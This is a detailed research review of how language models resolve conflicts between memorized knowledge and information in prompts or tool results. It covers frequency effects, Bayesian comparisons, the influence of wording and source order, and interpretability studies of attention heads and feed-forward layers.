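In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested the frequency effect on 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They repeated an earlier experiment by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick in which a prompt states, for instance, that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for Poland's capital. The new version has 47,299 such prompts for 218 countries, along with smaller sets on athletes, books, companies and languages. The researchers estimated how often each country appears in the training data from how common its name is in a general collection of text.

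Of the 31 models, 17 gave the memorized capital clearly more often for countries with more common names. Pythia-12B gave it for 11% of prompts about countries in the rarest tenth by name and 75% of prompts about those in the most common tenth. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 11% and 9%.

The exceptions may arise because Qwen3 learned from about 36 trillion tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion, and so stored even rare capitals firmly. Country names may also appear at different frequencies in Qwen3's training data, which is not public, than in general text. A simpler possible explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the memorized capital in under 3% of cases at every level of frequency, which left almost no room for an effect to appear. That does not explain the result for its base version, which gave the memorized capital in 21% to 32% of cases with no upward trend.

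The study also varied several other factors:

| Factor | Effect |
|---|---|
| Model size | Larger models gave more memorized answers (rank correlation 0.53 over all types of fact) |
| Training after the base model | Memorized answers fell by 13 points on average in Qwen3 and rose by 21 in Ministral-3 Instruct |
| Form of the question | Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital 0% of the time in question-and-answer form, and 95% after "Of course, the capital of…" |
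| A fluent passage supporting the false claim | False answers rose in all 31 models, by a median of 19 points |
| 128 tokens of unrelated biology text | False answers rose from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B, but fell by 39 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model |
| Repeating the false statement once | Every Pythia model preferred the false capital in 85% to 97% of cases |

The size effect confirms what Yu and colleagues' results had suggested, but part of it arises because small models lack the relevant knowledge. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name the author of any of the test books even when the prompt contained no conflicting information, so they had no memorized answer for the prompt to override. Some of the apparent adoption of the prompt's answer was also just copying. When the prompt said that the capital was *not* London, the smallest Pythia model still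 preferred London 97% of the time, compared with 96% without the "not", while in Pythia-12B the rate fell from 51% to 9%.

Fouilhé and colleagues therefore confirm that frequency matters in many models, but changing the form of the question can matter more. They had the models complete bare text in ten tokens, without the chat format that products use or room for reasoning, so the percentages may not apply to agents.

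### Comparison with Bayes' rule

Under Bayes' rule, both confidence and plausibility should matter. In the olanzapine case, suppose a model gives 45 mg a 5% chance of being the true maximum and 300 mg a 0.01% chance. Suppose also that pages of this kind are right 90% of the time, and that a mistaken page is equally likely to show any of 20 wrong figures. The model should then give 45 mg a probability of about 90% after reading a page that states it, but give 300 mg only about 2% after reading a page that states that figure. GPT-4o accepted 45 mg and rejected 300 mg, which is consistent with this calculation, although 45 mg was false.

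Whether the model should accept the 300 mg figure depends on how reliable the source is. If such pages were right 99.9% of the time, the probability that the figure is correct would be 67%, and the model should accept it even though it is surprising. A Bayesian reader also updates its estimate of the source's reliability as it reads. *Same Answer, Different Future* describes an observer who thinks a source is either right or uninformative and updates the probability of each case as new evidence arrives. If one figure on a page later proves impossible, the model should trust the page's other figures somewhat less.

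ClashEval's curves are flatter than the rule implies. For a given source and size of error, a Bayesian model would follow the document below some threshold of confidence and ignore it above, as in the earlier shop example. The rate at which the tested models followed the document instead fell by at most 45 percentage points across the range of confidence. Some of this flatness is reasonable, because the threshold varies between questions and the models' confidence is poorly calibrated.

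Whether a model follows documents too often also depends on how often the documents are wrong. In the version of ClashEval used by *Don't Pick a Winner*, 89% of the documents had been altered. Llama 3.1 8B scored about −40 (correct answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions) when it read them in the ordinary way. A method that ignored the documents and declined to answer 62% of the questions scored −9.5. On the unaltered documents, the same method did far worse than a system that used them. The models were not told that most documents were false, so following them might have been reasonable with ordinary documents.

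Models also differ in how strongly they respond to the same evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) showed models up to 16 pieces of evidence about scientific hypotheses and tracked their beliefs. On average, the evidence multiplied the odds in favor of the truth by about 2.7 for Qwen3 without reasoning and about 1.4 for Claude Opus 5, which moved least. The measure does not include each model's starting belief, so a stronger prior alone does not explain the difference.

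Models that resist surprising evidence too strongly reject claims that are true. Sun and colleagues collected 3,995 true claims about events after the models' training data ended, all of which the models had judged false when given no evidence. They then gave the models correct evidence from the references on Wikipedia's current-events pages. Phi-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still rejected about three quarters of the claims, and DeepSeek-V3 rejected 43%. In ClashEval, models discarded correct documents only 4% to 7% of the time, but the task was different. They had to supply a missing detail, such as the number of points a player scored, rather than reverse a verdict on a whole claim.

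Llama 3 8B rejected only 3% of the true claims in the news test, and it kept just 30% of its confident correct verdicts in the tests with false evidence. But models that rejected more of the true claims were not always harder to mislead. Qwen3-32B rejected 11% of them and Phi-4 rejected 75%, yet they kept about the same share of their confident correct verdicts, 51% and 49%. Every claim in the news test was true, so a model that readily answers "true" would do well on it without judging the evidence.

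## How wording, source and task change what a model accepts

Two passages can give the same false value and have very different effects on a model's answer. Under Bayes' rule, a claim's wording should matter only if true and false claims have that wording at different rates. A hedge such as "I think" is usually informative, because people tend to hedge when they are unsure. Models respond to hedges, but they also respond to the order in which two passages appear in a prompt, which is usually unrelated to which passage is true.

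### Generated passages and swapped names

Swapping one name for another, as Longpre and colleagues did, can leave clues to the original answer. Xie and colleagues give an example in which "London" replaced "Washington D.C.", so that the passage placed the Washington Monument in London, the capital of the USA. ChatGPT still answered Washington D.C. To see whether models would accept a more coherent passage, the researchers tested eight models of 2023 as follows:

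1. The model answers a question closed-book and writes a short passage in support of its answer.
2. The researchers pick a different answer, and ChatGPT writes a passage from scratch to support it.
3. A separate model checks that each passage supports its answer.
4. The tested model answers again with its own passage in the prompt. If its answer changes, the researchers drop the question, because the prior was not firm.

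One of the generated passages made Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentioned a government website and a royal palace there.

Models often kept their prior answer when a passage had a swapped name, but usually gave it up when the passage was generated. Xie and colleagues attribute this to coherence. But the generated passages also contained invented supporting details and had no leftover clues such as the monument, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coherence. Not every change of answer was a mistake, because GPT-4 answered 49% of the main question set wrongly without a passage, and in those cases the new passage supported the true answer.

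Models returned to their prior answers when the prompt also contained a passage that supported those answers. The table shows the memorization ratio (the percentage of answers that match the prior, excluding "uncertain" answers) on the main question set.

| Passages for and against the prior | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for, 2 against | 3.7 | 8.9 | 15.8 | 3.0 |
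| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0 | 50.3 | 15.8 | 21.6 |
| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0 | 65.4 | 56.8 | 58.4 |
| 2 for, 2 against | 63.3 | 75.4 | 53.9 | 62.9 |
| 2 for, 1 against | 86.2 | 91.0 | 69.9 | 72.9 |

Xie and colleagues call this return to the prior confirmation bias, but whether it is a bias depends on where the supporting passage came from. If one passage supports the prior and another opposes it, and the two are independent and equally reliable, they cancel out. A model that was confident in its prior should then return to it every time, and by that standard ChatGPT's 43% is too low. But in the test with one passage on each side, the model had written the supporting passage itself, so that passage added no new information. If the model could tell that it had written the passage, it should have answered as if it had seen only the opposing one.

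The supporting passage also didn't need to contain an argument. When the researchers cut it down to its bare answer, ChatGPT kept its prior 43.9% of the time, compared with 42.7% when both passages were complete. This fits the finding by Kortukov and colleagues that a model is more likely to keep a wrong answer if that answer appears anywhere in the document. Cutting only the opposing passage to its bare answer, however, reduced how often ChatGPT chose the new answer from 56.7% to 18.8%. Many tools return a bare value such as 14, which may put them at a disadvantage against a prior that the customer has already mentioned, though neither study tested this.

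### Order and repetition

The order of the passages affected the older models differently. With one passage on each side, putting the opposing passage first instead of second lowered ChatGPT's memorization ratio from 46.7% to 40.1%, so it slightly favored the first passage. Llama 2 7B strongly favored the second, and its ratio rose from 33.3% to 82.8%. GPT-4's ratio hardly changed.

More recent studies mostly find that models favor the first passage. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) gave six open models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with two real web pages, one correct and one incorrect.

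| Pages in the prompt | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 82.4 |
| Correct page only | 91.6 |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5 |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5 |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4 |

When the correct page came first, the effects of the two pages roughly cancelled out on average. Reversing the order lowered scores by an average of 11 points and changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. All six models did better with the correct page first, but the difference was only 2 points for Qwen3.5-9B, the newest. The researchers read each answer from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word, so the models could not reason about the disagreement before answering. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) also reports a bias towards the first piece of evidence.

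The number of passages is more informative than their order, provided they are independent, like the two unrelated databases in the shop example. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested whether models distinguish independent texts from restatements of one text. Four models first answered controversial yes-or-no questions without documents, then received up to ten texts that opposed their answer. These texts were either different web pages or paraphrases of a single page.

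All four models changed their answer more often after the paraphrases than after different pages, by 6 to 12 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B changed its answer on 69.8% of questions with paraphrases and 62.9% with different pages. Different pages changed more answers when the model saw only one or two texts, but paraphrases changed more as the number of texts grew. The comparison may be somewhat unfair because the average question had fewer than five web pages on each side, so some sets of paraphrases may have been larger. The paraphrases may also have been clearer than ordinary web text because GPT-4o wrote them. Still, a third or fourth paraphrase should have had little effect on a model that recognized the copies. Repetition had less effect when the prompt already contained one page on each side.

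### Relevance and signs of credibility

People judge a web page partly by its references, its tone and who published it. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested whether language models use similar signs in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They had GPT-4 write contentious questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and searched Google for pages on both sides. From each page they kept the passage most relevant to the question, without its web address or date. The set they used for Llama 2 Chat had 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

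A model then read one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no" and had to answer from those texts alone. A passage's *win rate* is the share of its trials in which the model gave the answer that the passage supports. If a "yes" passage is paired with five "no" passages, each in both orders, and the model answers "yes" in seven of the ten trials, the passage's win rate is 70%.

In four of the five models, a passage's similarity to the question strongly predicted its win rate. The exception was GPT-4, for which the analysis had only 38 passages. The passage's readability and variety of vocabulary made no difference in any model.

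The researchers then edited the "yes" passages, and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end:

- **Edits for relevance** raised the win rate substantially. These included adding keywords, or opening the passage with a sentence that repeated the question.
- **Edits for style** had no effect or lowered it. These included adding scientific references, an author's contact details or more background information, and making the text more confident, technical or objective.

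Some of the relevance edits also strengthened the evidence. One added a sentence that made the answer obvious, and another emphasized the sentences that answered the question. Repeating the question is a cleaner test of relevance because it adds no evidence for either answer.

The results for style do not show that models ignore the quality of sources. A genuine reference gives a reader some evidence, because someone did the work it describes. Here, a language model added the references after being told not to change the content, so they were no evidence that the claim was true, and a model that ignored them made no mistake. The tested models also never saw who had published a page. *MillStone* (2025) raises the further problem that the wording of the study's prompts may have pushed the models towards one answer.

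Asking models which evidence convinces them is not a good substitute for these tests. Their credibility ratings for single passages had little relation to the win rates. In a similar check by Naphade, Llama 3.1 70B correctly named the document that most influenced its answer for only 26% of questions.

### Hedges, authority and tone

Suppose a model is 70% sure that a shop's return period is 30 days, and the only alternative is 14. It then reads a help page that says plainly that the period is 14 days. If such statements are right 90% of the time, the probability of 14 days rises to 79%, and the model should switch. If the source is instead a forum post that says "I think it's 14 days", and hedged posts are right 60% of the time, the probability rises only to 39%, and the model should stay with 30. A cheerful or formal tone should not change either probability unless it is linked to accuracy.

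In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) compared 19 ways of expressing a false belief. These differed in grammatical form, the source given for the claim, the speaker's certainty, and tone. They used templates to express each of 3,462 false facts in all 19 ways, which produced 65,778 statements.

The researchers tested 18 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and analyzed the 16 that answered enough of the factual questions correctly. For example, after a statement that London is the capital of France, they asked a model whether the capital was Paris and, separately, whether it was London. They counted the statement as accepted only if the model answered "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. For each model, they included only facts for which it had answered both questions correctly beforehand,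 so every acceptance replaced a correct prior answer.

| Rank compared with chance | Types of statement |
|---|---|
| Accepted more | Child-directed ("Okay sweetie, so…"), command ("Remember that…"), formal, appeal to authority ("According to the World Factbook…"), supposition ("Suppose…"), emotional appeal |
| No clear difference | Plain statement, background assumption, "if A, then B", hearsay ("I've heard that…"), strong certainty ("definitely"), informal, poetic, sarcastic, social-media style |
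| Accepted less | Counterfactual ("If Berlin weren't…"), another person's belief ("My brother believes…"), weak certainty ("might be"), question ("Isn't London…?") |

The significance test compared each type's average rank across models, so it shows which types were consistently more persuasive rather than how many points each one added.

Some of these differences make sense. "Might be" and "my brother believes" signal weaker evidence, and a reference work is a better source than most, if the citation is real. A counterfactual about Berlin doesn't claim that London is the capital. A model that answers "London" after "suppose" may just be going along with the user's premise. But neither talking to a model as if it were a child nor telling it to remember a claim affects whether the claim is true. Sarcasm should have lowered acceptance, since "Oh sure, everyone knows" implies that the speaker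 believes the opposite.

Larger Gemma and Llama models accepted fewer of the false statements. Most models also accepted fewer after instruction training, but acceptance rose by 18.1 points for Qwen3-8B. Du and colleagues suggest that instruction training lowers acceptance by making models attend more closely to instructions in the prompt, though that would more naturally explain an increase. The study used short template sentences and yes-or-no answers, so it provides little evidence about how an agent would treat a hedge in a long web page.

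Wording that signals stronger evidence can also raise a model's confidence without making it more accurate. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), models stated higher confidence when the evidence was more credible, specific and recent, but their accuracy did not always improve. The benchmark *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) varies a source's track record, independence and quality of evidence separately from text order and repetition.

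### What the task requires

Whether a model should accept a passage also depends on what the user has asked for. A model summarizing a false article should report the article's claims, even though it should reject them in a fact-check. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts the same and changed the task. For each model, they collected questions that it consistently answered the same way, and paired them with passages that agreed or disagreed with its answer. Some of the contradictions were plausible and came from real disputes between sources, while GPT-4o wrote the implausible ones.

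The table shows accuracy in percent for two open models. An answer counts as correct if it is the one the instruction calls for, whether or not it is true.

| Model and instruction | Passage agrees with prior | Plausible contradiction | Plausible, with explanation | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, use only the passage | 65.3 | 28.5 | 42.2 | 38.2 |
| Mistral 7B, ignore the passage | 62.6 | 18.4 | 6.4 | 51.4 |
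| Qwen2.5 14B, use only the passage | 87.4 | 70.2 | 85.5 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, ignore the passage | 76.7 | 25.7 | 4.1 | 48.4 |

Models performed worse under both instructions when the passage contradicted their prior knowledge. A model told to use only the passage sometimes relied on its prior knowledge instead, and a model told to ignore the passage often followed it. Contradictions made little difference when the task was just to copy a sentence from the passage.

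GPT-5.2 also had difficulty following instructions to ignore the passage or to use only the passage. When told to ignore it, the model's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% with a plausible contradiction, but only to 71.8% with an implausible one. When told to use only the passage, it lost about 31 points with an implausible contradiction. The paper calls this the largest such drop, although its results show Qwen2.5 14B losing 46 points. More forceful instructions changed the scores of two smaller models but not the overall pattern.

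The explanations in the table are rationales for the contradicting answer that GPT-4o added to the passage. They made models rely more on the passage, which helped four of the five open models when they needed the passage and hurt all five when they didn't. Part of the effect may come from length and repetition. When Sun and colleagues instead repeated the original passage until it was as long as the explained version, models did about as well or better on passage-only questions, and their performance suffered less when they had to ignore the passage.

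After models gave their first answer, Naphade asked them to reason step by step about the documents. The average probability of "yes" changed by less than half a percentage point, though larger shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled each other out.

Models did worst when they had to combine a passage with their own knowledge. In one task, the prompt included a warning that the passage might be unreliable, along with instructions to use both sources and give every correct option. When the passage plausibly contradicted the model's knowledge, the five open models gave exactly the two competing answers in at most 2.1% of cases.

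The same conflict can affect the scoring of these experiments, because many researchers use a language model as the grader. On 50 free-text answers, GPT-4o agreed less with human graders than the humans did with each other (0.79 against 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). In one case, a passage said that toothache can be treated at home and recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The tested model repeated this, which matched the reference answer of "yes", but GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous.

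## How the two answers compete inside the network

Some researchers have studied which parts of the network produce the memorized answer and which produce the one stated in the prompt. Many of them used prompts like "The capital of France is London. The capital of France is". The model continues with "Paris" if it recalls the fact and "London" if it copies the prompt.

### The parts of a transformer

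Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running total, called the *residual stream*. Two kinds of component do the adding:

- *Attention heads* bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each layer has several heads, and each head computes how much weight to give every earlier token.
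- *Feed-forward layers* process one token at a time. Earlier research identified them as the main store of memorized facts.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last token into a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities. Because the vector is a sum, researchers can estimate how much each component adds to the logits of "Paris" and "London". They can also apply the same conversion at an earlier layer to see which answer scores higher there, a method called the *logit lens*, though it can mislead, especially in early layers.

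These readings alone don't show what causes an answer, so researchers also intervene. They *knock out* a component by setting its output to zero, or *patch* it by inserting the output it produced on a different prompt. If replacing a head's output with its output from a prompt without "London" makes "Paris" more likely, that head was pushing the model toward "London".

### One prompt through the layers

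Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced a version of the capital prompt through GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 48 layers and 1,200 heads. They found three stages:

1. In the early layers, feed-forward layers enrich the vectors of the words, so that the vector at "France" carries information about France.
2. Attention then passes the question to the last token, beginning with the relation ("capital of") and continuing with the subject ("France").
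3. From about the 24th layer on, attention heads bring candidate answers to the last token. Some draw "Paris" from the vector at "France", and others copy "London".

When the model answered from memory, blocking attention from the last token to the stated city made the memorized answer more likely, while blocking attention to the country's name in the false statement made that answer less likely. Using the logit lens, Fouilhé and colleagues found similar timing in all four of their model families, with the two answers separating clearly only in the second half of the network.

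Recall is itself a sum of several contributions. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads that respond to the subject and bring up many facts about it, including irrelevant ones, and heads that respond to the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers. Other heads do both. In ordinary recall, "Paris" gets the highest score because these contributions add up. Heads that raise the scores of capital cities in general would presumably raise the score of "London" too.

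### The early picture of memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, calculated how much each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B favored the memorized capital over the one stated in the prompt. They then multiplied the contribution of one head in layer 15 by −0.7. Over 62,992 prompts, stated answers rose from 26% to 86%, and memorized answers fell from 43% to 4%. Because the negative factor reverses the head's contribution instead of removing it, this result overstates the head's normal influence. Amplifying the same head raised memorized answers only to 50%.

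This head mostly promoted words related to geography. On a broader set of facts, the same edit reduced both memorized answers and answers stated in the context, and increased invalid ones, so the head did not control the choice between memory and context in general.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found that a model can also give the true answer because some attention heads weaken the false answer stated in the prompt. They gave the 12-layer GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model chose the stated answer 96% of the time. Two late heads supplied about 70% of the push against it by reading "Google" and lowering its logit, without a comparable increase for "Apple". Multiplying these heads' attention to the stated answer by five raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. A similar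 edit to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

Jin and colleagues went further and removed whole groups of heads. To score a head, they used a method called path patching, which needs three runs:

1. The model reads the normal prompt, and the researchers record every head's output.
2. The model reads a prompt in which a placeholder replaces the stated city, and they record the outputs again.
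3. The model reads the normal prompt once more, with every head fixed at its output from the first run except the one under test, which receives its output from the second.

The change in the final answer's score measures that head's own contribution. On capital questions, pruning the heads that favored the stated answer raised the share of memorized answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. Pruning the heads that favored memory raised the share of stated answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. Pruning the same heads also affected answers about other kinds of fact, though often less. Jin and colleagues didn't test how pruning affected the models' other abilities.

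A replication by Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, supports the findings of Ortu and colleagues on the two original models but shows how narrow they are. Even without the false statement, GPT-2's top prediction was the true answer on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so many prompts involved no firm prior. On a corrected set, the edit still raised true answers from 5% to 46%, but rewording the second sentence as a question raised them to 50% without the edit. With both changes, the model gave the true answer 64% of the time and the stated one 4% of the time. Nearly a third of its answers were neither, so weakening the stated answer doesn't guarantee the true one.

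The edit also worked better for some types of fact than others. It worked best in categories such as vehicles and computers, where product names like "Microsoft Office 2007" often contain the answer. These two categories made up over half of the original prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, which is only slightly larger than Pythia-6.9B, comparable edits raised the share of true answers from 15% to just 22%. Either more heads are involved in this model, or the logit lens fails to identify the right ones.

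### Heads that change sides

The larger problem for this picture is that a head's role depends on the prompt. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) gave Gemma 2B, a small Google model, a single false sentence and ranked its heads by how much knocking out each one raised the probability of the false answer. They then repeated the knockouts with a coherent false passage in place of the sentence.

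| Head knocked out | Change in stated answer, single sentence | Change in stated answer, passage | Change in memorized answer, passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

After a single sentence, all four heads worked against the stated answer. With the passage, two of them supported it. (The paper calls these "context heads", although Jin and colleagues would class a head as a memory head if removing it helps the stated answer. The reversal is the same under either name.)

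Useful edits also interfered with one another. With a coherent false passage, Gemma gave the memorized answer a probability of 0.03. Knocking out the best head raised this to 0.12, and knocking out the best three raised it to 0.24, but knocking out ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues attribute this interference to the order of the layers, because an edit in an early layer changes the input of every later head.

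Their method, JUICE (short for "Just Run Twice"), avoids the interference as follows:

1. On four example prompts, the researchers scale each head's output up or down. They keep a handful of heads, such as five, that help the desired answer without hurting it in any type of conflict.
2. The model reads the real prompt without edits, and the program saves those heads' outputs.
3. The model reads the prompt again, and the program adds scaled copies of the saved outputs to the same heads. A negative scale subtracts them.

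A small theoretical model shows why the second run helps. In a two-layer transformer trained both to recall facts and to copy, a single head can learn both tasks. It recalls the fact when

exp(C₁) × C₃ < exp(C₂) × C₄

and otherwise copies. Here C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the stated answer and to the subject, while C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it writes the copied word and the remembered fact. If an edit removes the earlier head that helps locate the stated answer, this head turns to recall. A one-pass method that also removes it would then delete the fact it was meant to restore. JUICE instead subtracts what the head contributed before any edit.

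The table gives the percentage of true answers, averaged over six kinds of fact. "Pruning" is the method from Jin and colleagues, and "one pass" is JUICE without the second run.

| Model and method | No conflict | False sentence | False passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, unedited | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 2B, pruning | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2B, one pass | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 |
| Gemma 2B, JUICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 |
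| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, pruning | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, one pass | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, JUICE | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

With JUICE, the false text made little difference in either model. The researchers chose the heads using only questions about capitals, but the edit also worked on questions about athletes, authors and companies. JUICE was less reliable at making models follow the context. Llama 3 8B's average over five such tests rose from 43% to 67%, but much of that gain came from a test of proverbs, where its score rose from 25% to 75%. On passages with swapped answers, which are closer to a tool result, it rose from 19% to 35%. JUICE also can't determine which source is right, so someone has to choose beforehand which one the model should favor.

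### A single direction for the choice

If heads take different roles on different prompts, something earlier in the network may set those roles. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on prompts that combined a false statement, a question and an instruction to either ignore the context or use only the context. They then patched attention outputs at the last token from a run with one instruction into a run with the other.

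Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. But the answer the model eventually gave stayed improbable until after layer 24, so the middle layers seem to encode which source to use before later layers produce the answer.

The researchers then found a single direction in the residual stream after layer 16 that controls this choice. If h is the vector at the last token and u is the direction, with length 1, the edited vector is

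h′ = (I − uuᵀ)h + c × u

The first term removes h's component along u, and the second replaces it with the chosen value c. With c = 6 the model should answer "London", and with c = −6 it should answer "Paris". Minder and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt and set only this value. The model gave the right answer for both settings on 83% of questions, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. The same direction worked on 73% of questions in the standard Instruct model, which had not had the special training. The base model scored 0% without examples in the prompt but did well with ten. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each had their own comparable direction.

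This is strong evidence that the direction can control which source a model uses, but weaker evidence about how a model chooses when no one tells it which to use, because the researchers found the direction by contrasting explicit instructions. They leave open whether the direction also affects instruction-following more generally.

### The role of feed-forward layers

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, place more of the responsibility on the feed-forward layers, where models store facts. They measured the share of active neurons in each of these layers in Llama 3 8B Instruct. In some middle-to-late layers, the share was higher for answers that contradicted an accurate passage. But the labels came from answers the model gave without the passage, and the answers that contradicted the passage were all wrong. The extra activity could therefore reflect harder questions instead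 of heavier use of memory.

ParamMute's intervention is more informative. It sets the output of eight such layers to zero and trains the model to rely on passages. The table shows averages over six question sets in which the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong.

| Version of the model | Gives the passage's answer (%) | Gives the memorized answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 63.4 | 10.9 |
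| Muting only | 68.6 | 6.3 |
| Training only | 69.5 | 7.0 |
| Both (ParamMute) | 69.5 | 6.2 |
| Training, with attention layers muted instead | 68.4 | 6.8 |
| Training, with random feed-forward layers muted | 67.7 | 7.2 |

Muting alone cut memorized answers by over 40%, so the chosen layers do contribute to them. But muting attention layers had almost the same effect, so this is poor evidence that feed-forward layers are the main cause. The muted layers' neighbors also do more than store facts, since muting ten layers made the model much worse at using the passage.

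### Whether the accounts fit together

Most of these findings could describe parts of one process. In that process, feed-forward layers store the fact about France, attention heads carry "Paris" or "London" to the last token, and a signal in the middle layers influences which answer arrives more strongly. That signal could also explain why heads switch from one answer to the other, since a head's output depends on the residual stream it receives. Minder and colleagues could not effectively patch either answer without layer 24, which suggests that both depend on this layer. None of these studies tested whether the signal affects the heads, for example by changing it and checking which heads switch answers.

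The idea of fixed memory heads and context heads fits less well. Some heads consistently promote either the memorized answer or the one in the context, and JUICE depends on finding them, but a head's effect on one type of prompt doesn't reliably predict its effect on another.

Findings on feed-forward layers also conflict. Ortu and colleagues found that attention contributed more to the competition, but they measured only what each component added directly at the last token. That measure would miss a fact that a feed-forward layer wrote at "France" and an attention head later carried to the last token. Jin and colleagues knocked out feed-forward layers at the other words too, and still found that late layers had little or no effect in GPT-2 XL. The difference from ParamMute may come from the models or the questions, but no study here compares the two methods on the same model.

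The interventions show that changing a component can change the answer, but not that the component normally determines it. Reversing a head, multiplying its attention by five or silencing a quarter of the feed-forward layers may put the network in a state that ordinary prompts never produce.

### From one-word answers to agent runs

The largest model any of these teams edited has 13 billion parameters. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* repeated its main observations of Llama 3.1 8B on a 20-billion-parameter model, but those observations concern how conflict appears in the residual stream, not which heads to edit. The facts were mostly well-known pairs, such as a country and its capital, and the researchers often measured only the next token.

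In an agent run, the model's prior answer is often already in the text, as the wrong answer of 18 was in the mathematics example, so the model can copy either that answer or the tool's. Jin and colleagues tested a simple version of this by giving GPT-2 XL prompts that stated both a country's true capital and a false one. The model chose the true capital 97.6% of the time, by copying it from the prompt rather than recalling it from the country's name. An edit that targets recall might therefore do little to stop an agent from copying a wrong answer it has already written down.

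Agents also have to reason from a tool result. The shop's agent must compare the 14-day limit with a purchase made 20 days ago before it can refuse the refund. Minder and colleagues found that models followed the context less well when it changed only one step of a calculation than when it stated the final answer. An agent also generates hundreds or thousands of tokens, so an edit that makes the model favor the database at one token would have to keep working as the model's reasoning fills the context.

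## Calculator, code and lookup results that models discard

Models sometimes call a tool, receive the correct result and then give a different answer. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, where models write programs and disregard the output. Researchers have also observed this behavior with lookups and with a calculator that applies medical rating rules.

### Reasoning with a code interpreter

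Tool-integrated reasoning is an agent loop in which the model reasons in words, runs a program in a code interpreter, reads the output and continues reasoning until it gives a final answer. The prior here is usually a conclusion the model has just reached rather than a memorized fact. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, studied the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models trained on its solutions. These models tended to work through a long calculation in words and write code only afterwards. Most of the programs one model wrote (the paper gives both 68% and 82%) checked a result it had already derived. The model's own answer is therefore often already in the context when the program's output arrives.

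Conflicts also seem to be more common in mathematics than in other subjects. When Cheng and colleagues compared models' answers from memory with their answers from tools, the two often differed on more than 70% of arithmetic and algorithmic tasks, versus 30% to 40% of common-sense questions. The small models that rarely got a correct answer from their tools probably raised these rates.

### How often models ignore a correct output

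Xu and colleagues used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions by models trained for tool-integrated reasoning. For each solution, they gave the auditing model the question, the reference answer and the full response. They had it label whether the reasoning contradicted the program's output and, if so, which of the two the final answer followed.

Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers involved a contradiction. In over half of the contradictions, the model kept to its own reasoning. That is not always a mistake, because the program may be wrong. The researchers therefore also counted the wrong answers in which the program had returned the correct result. These cases, which they call "Tool Ignored", made up at least 15% of the errors.

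In the example with the curve y = x²/2 − 9, the model kept its answer of 18 after its program returned 17. It could have ruled out 18 with one substitution, without knowing how reliable the program was. At x = 4, y is 8 − 9 = −1, so the point (4, −1) lies on the curve at a squared distance of 16 + 1 = 17 from the origin, and the minimum cannot be 18. The value 18 is the squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the x-axis, since y = 0 there and x² = 18.

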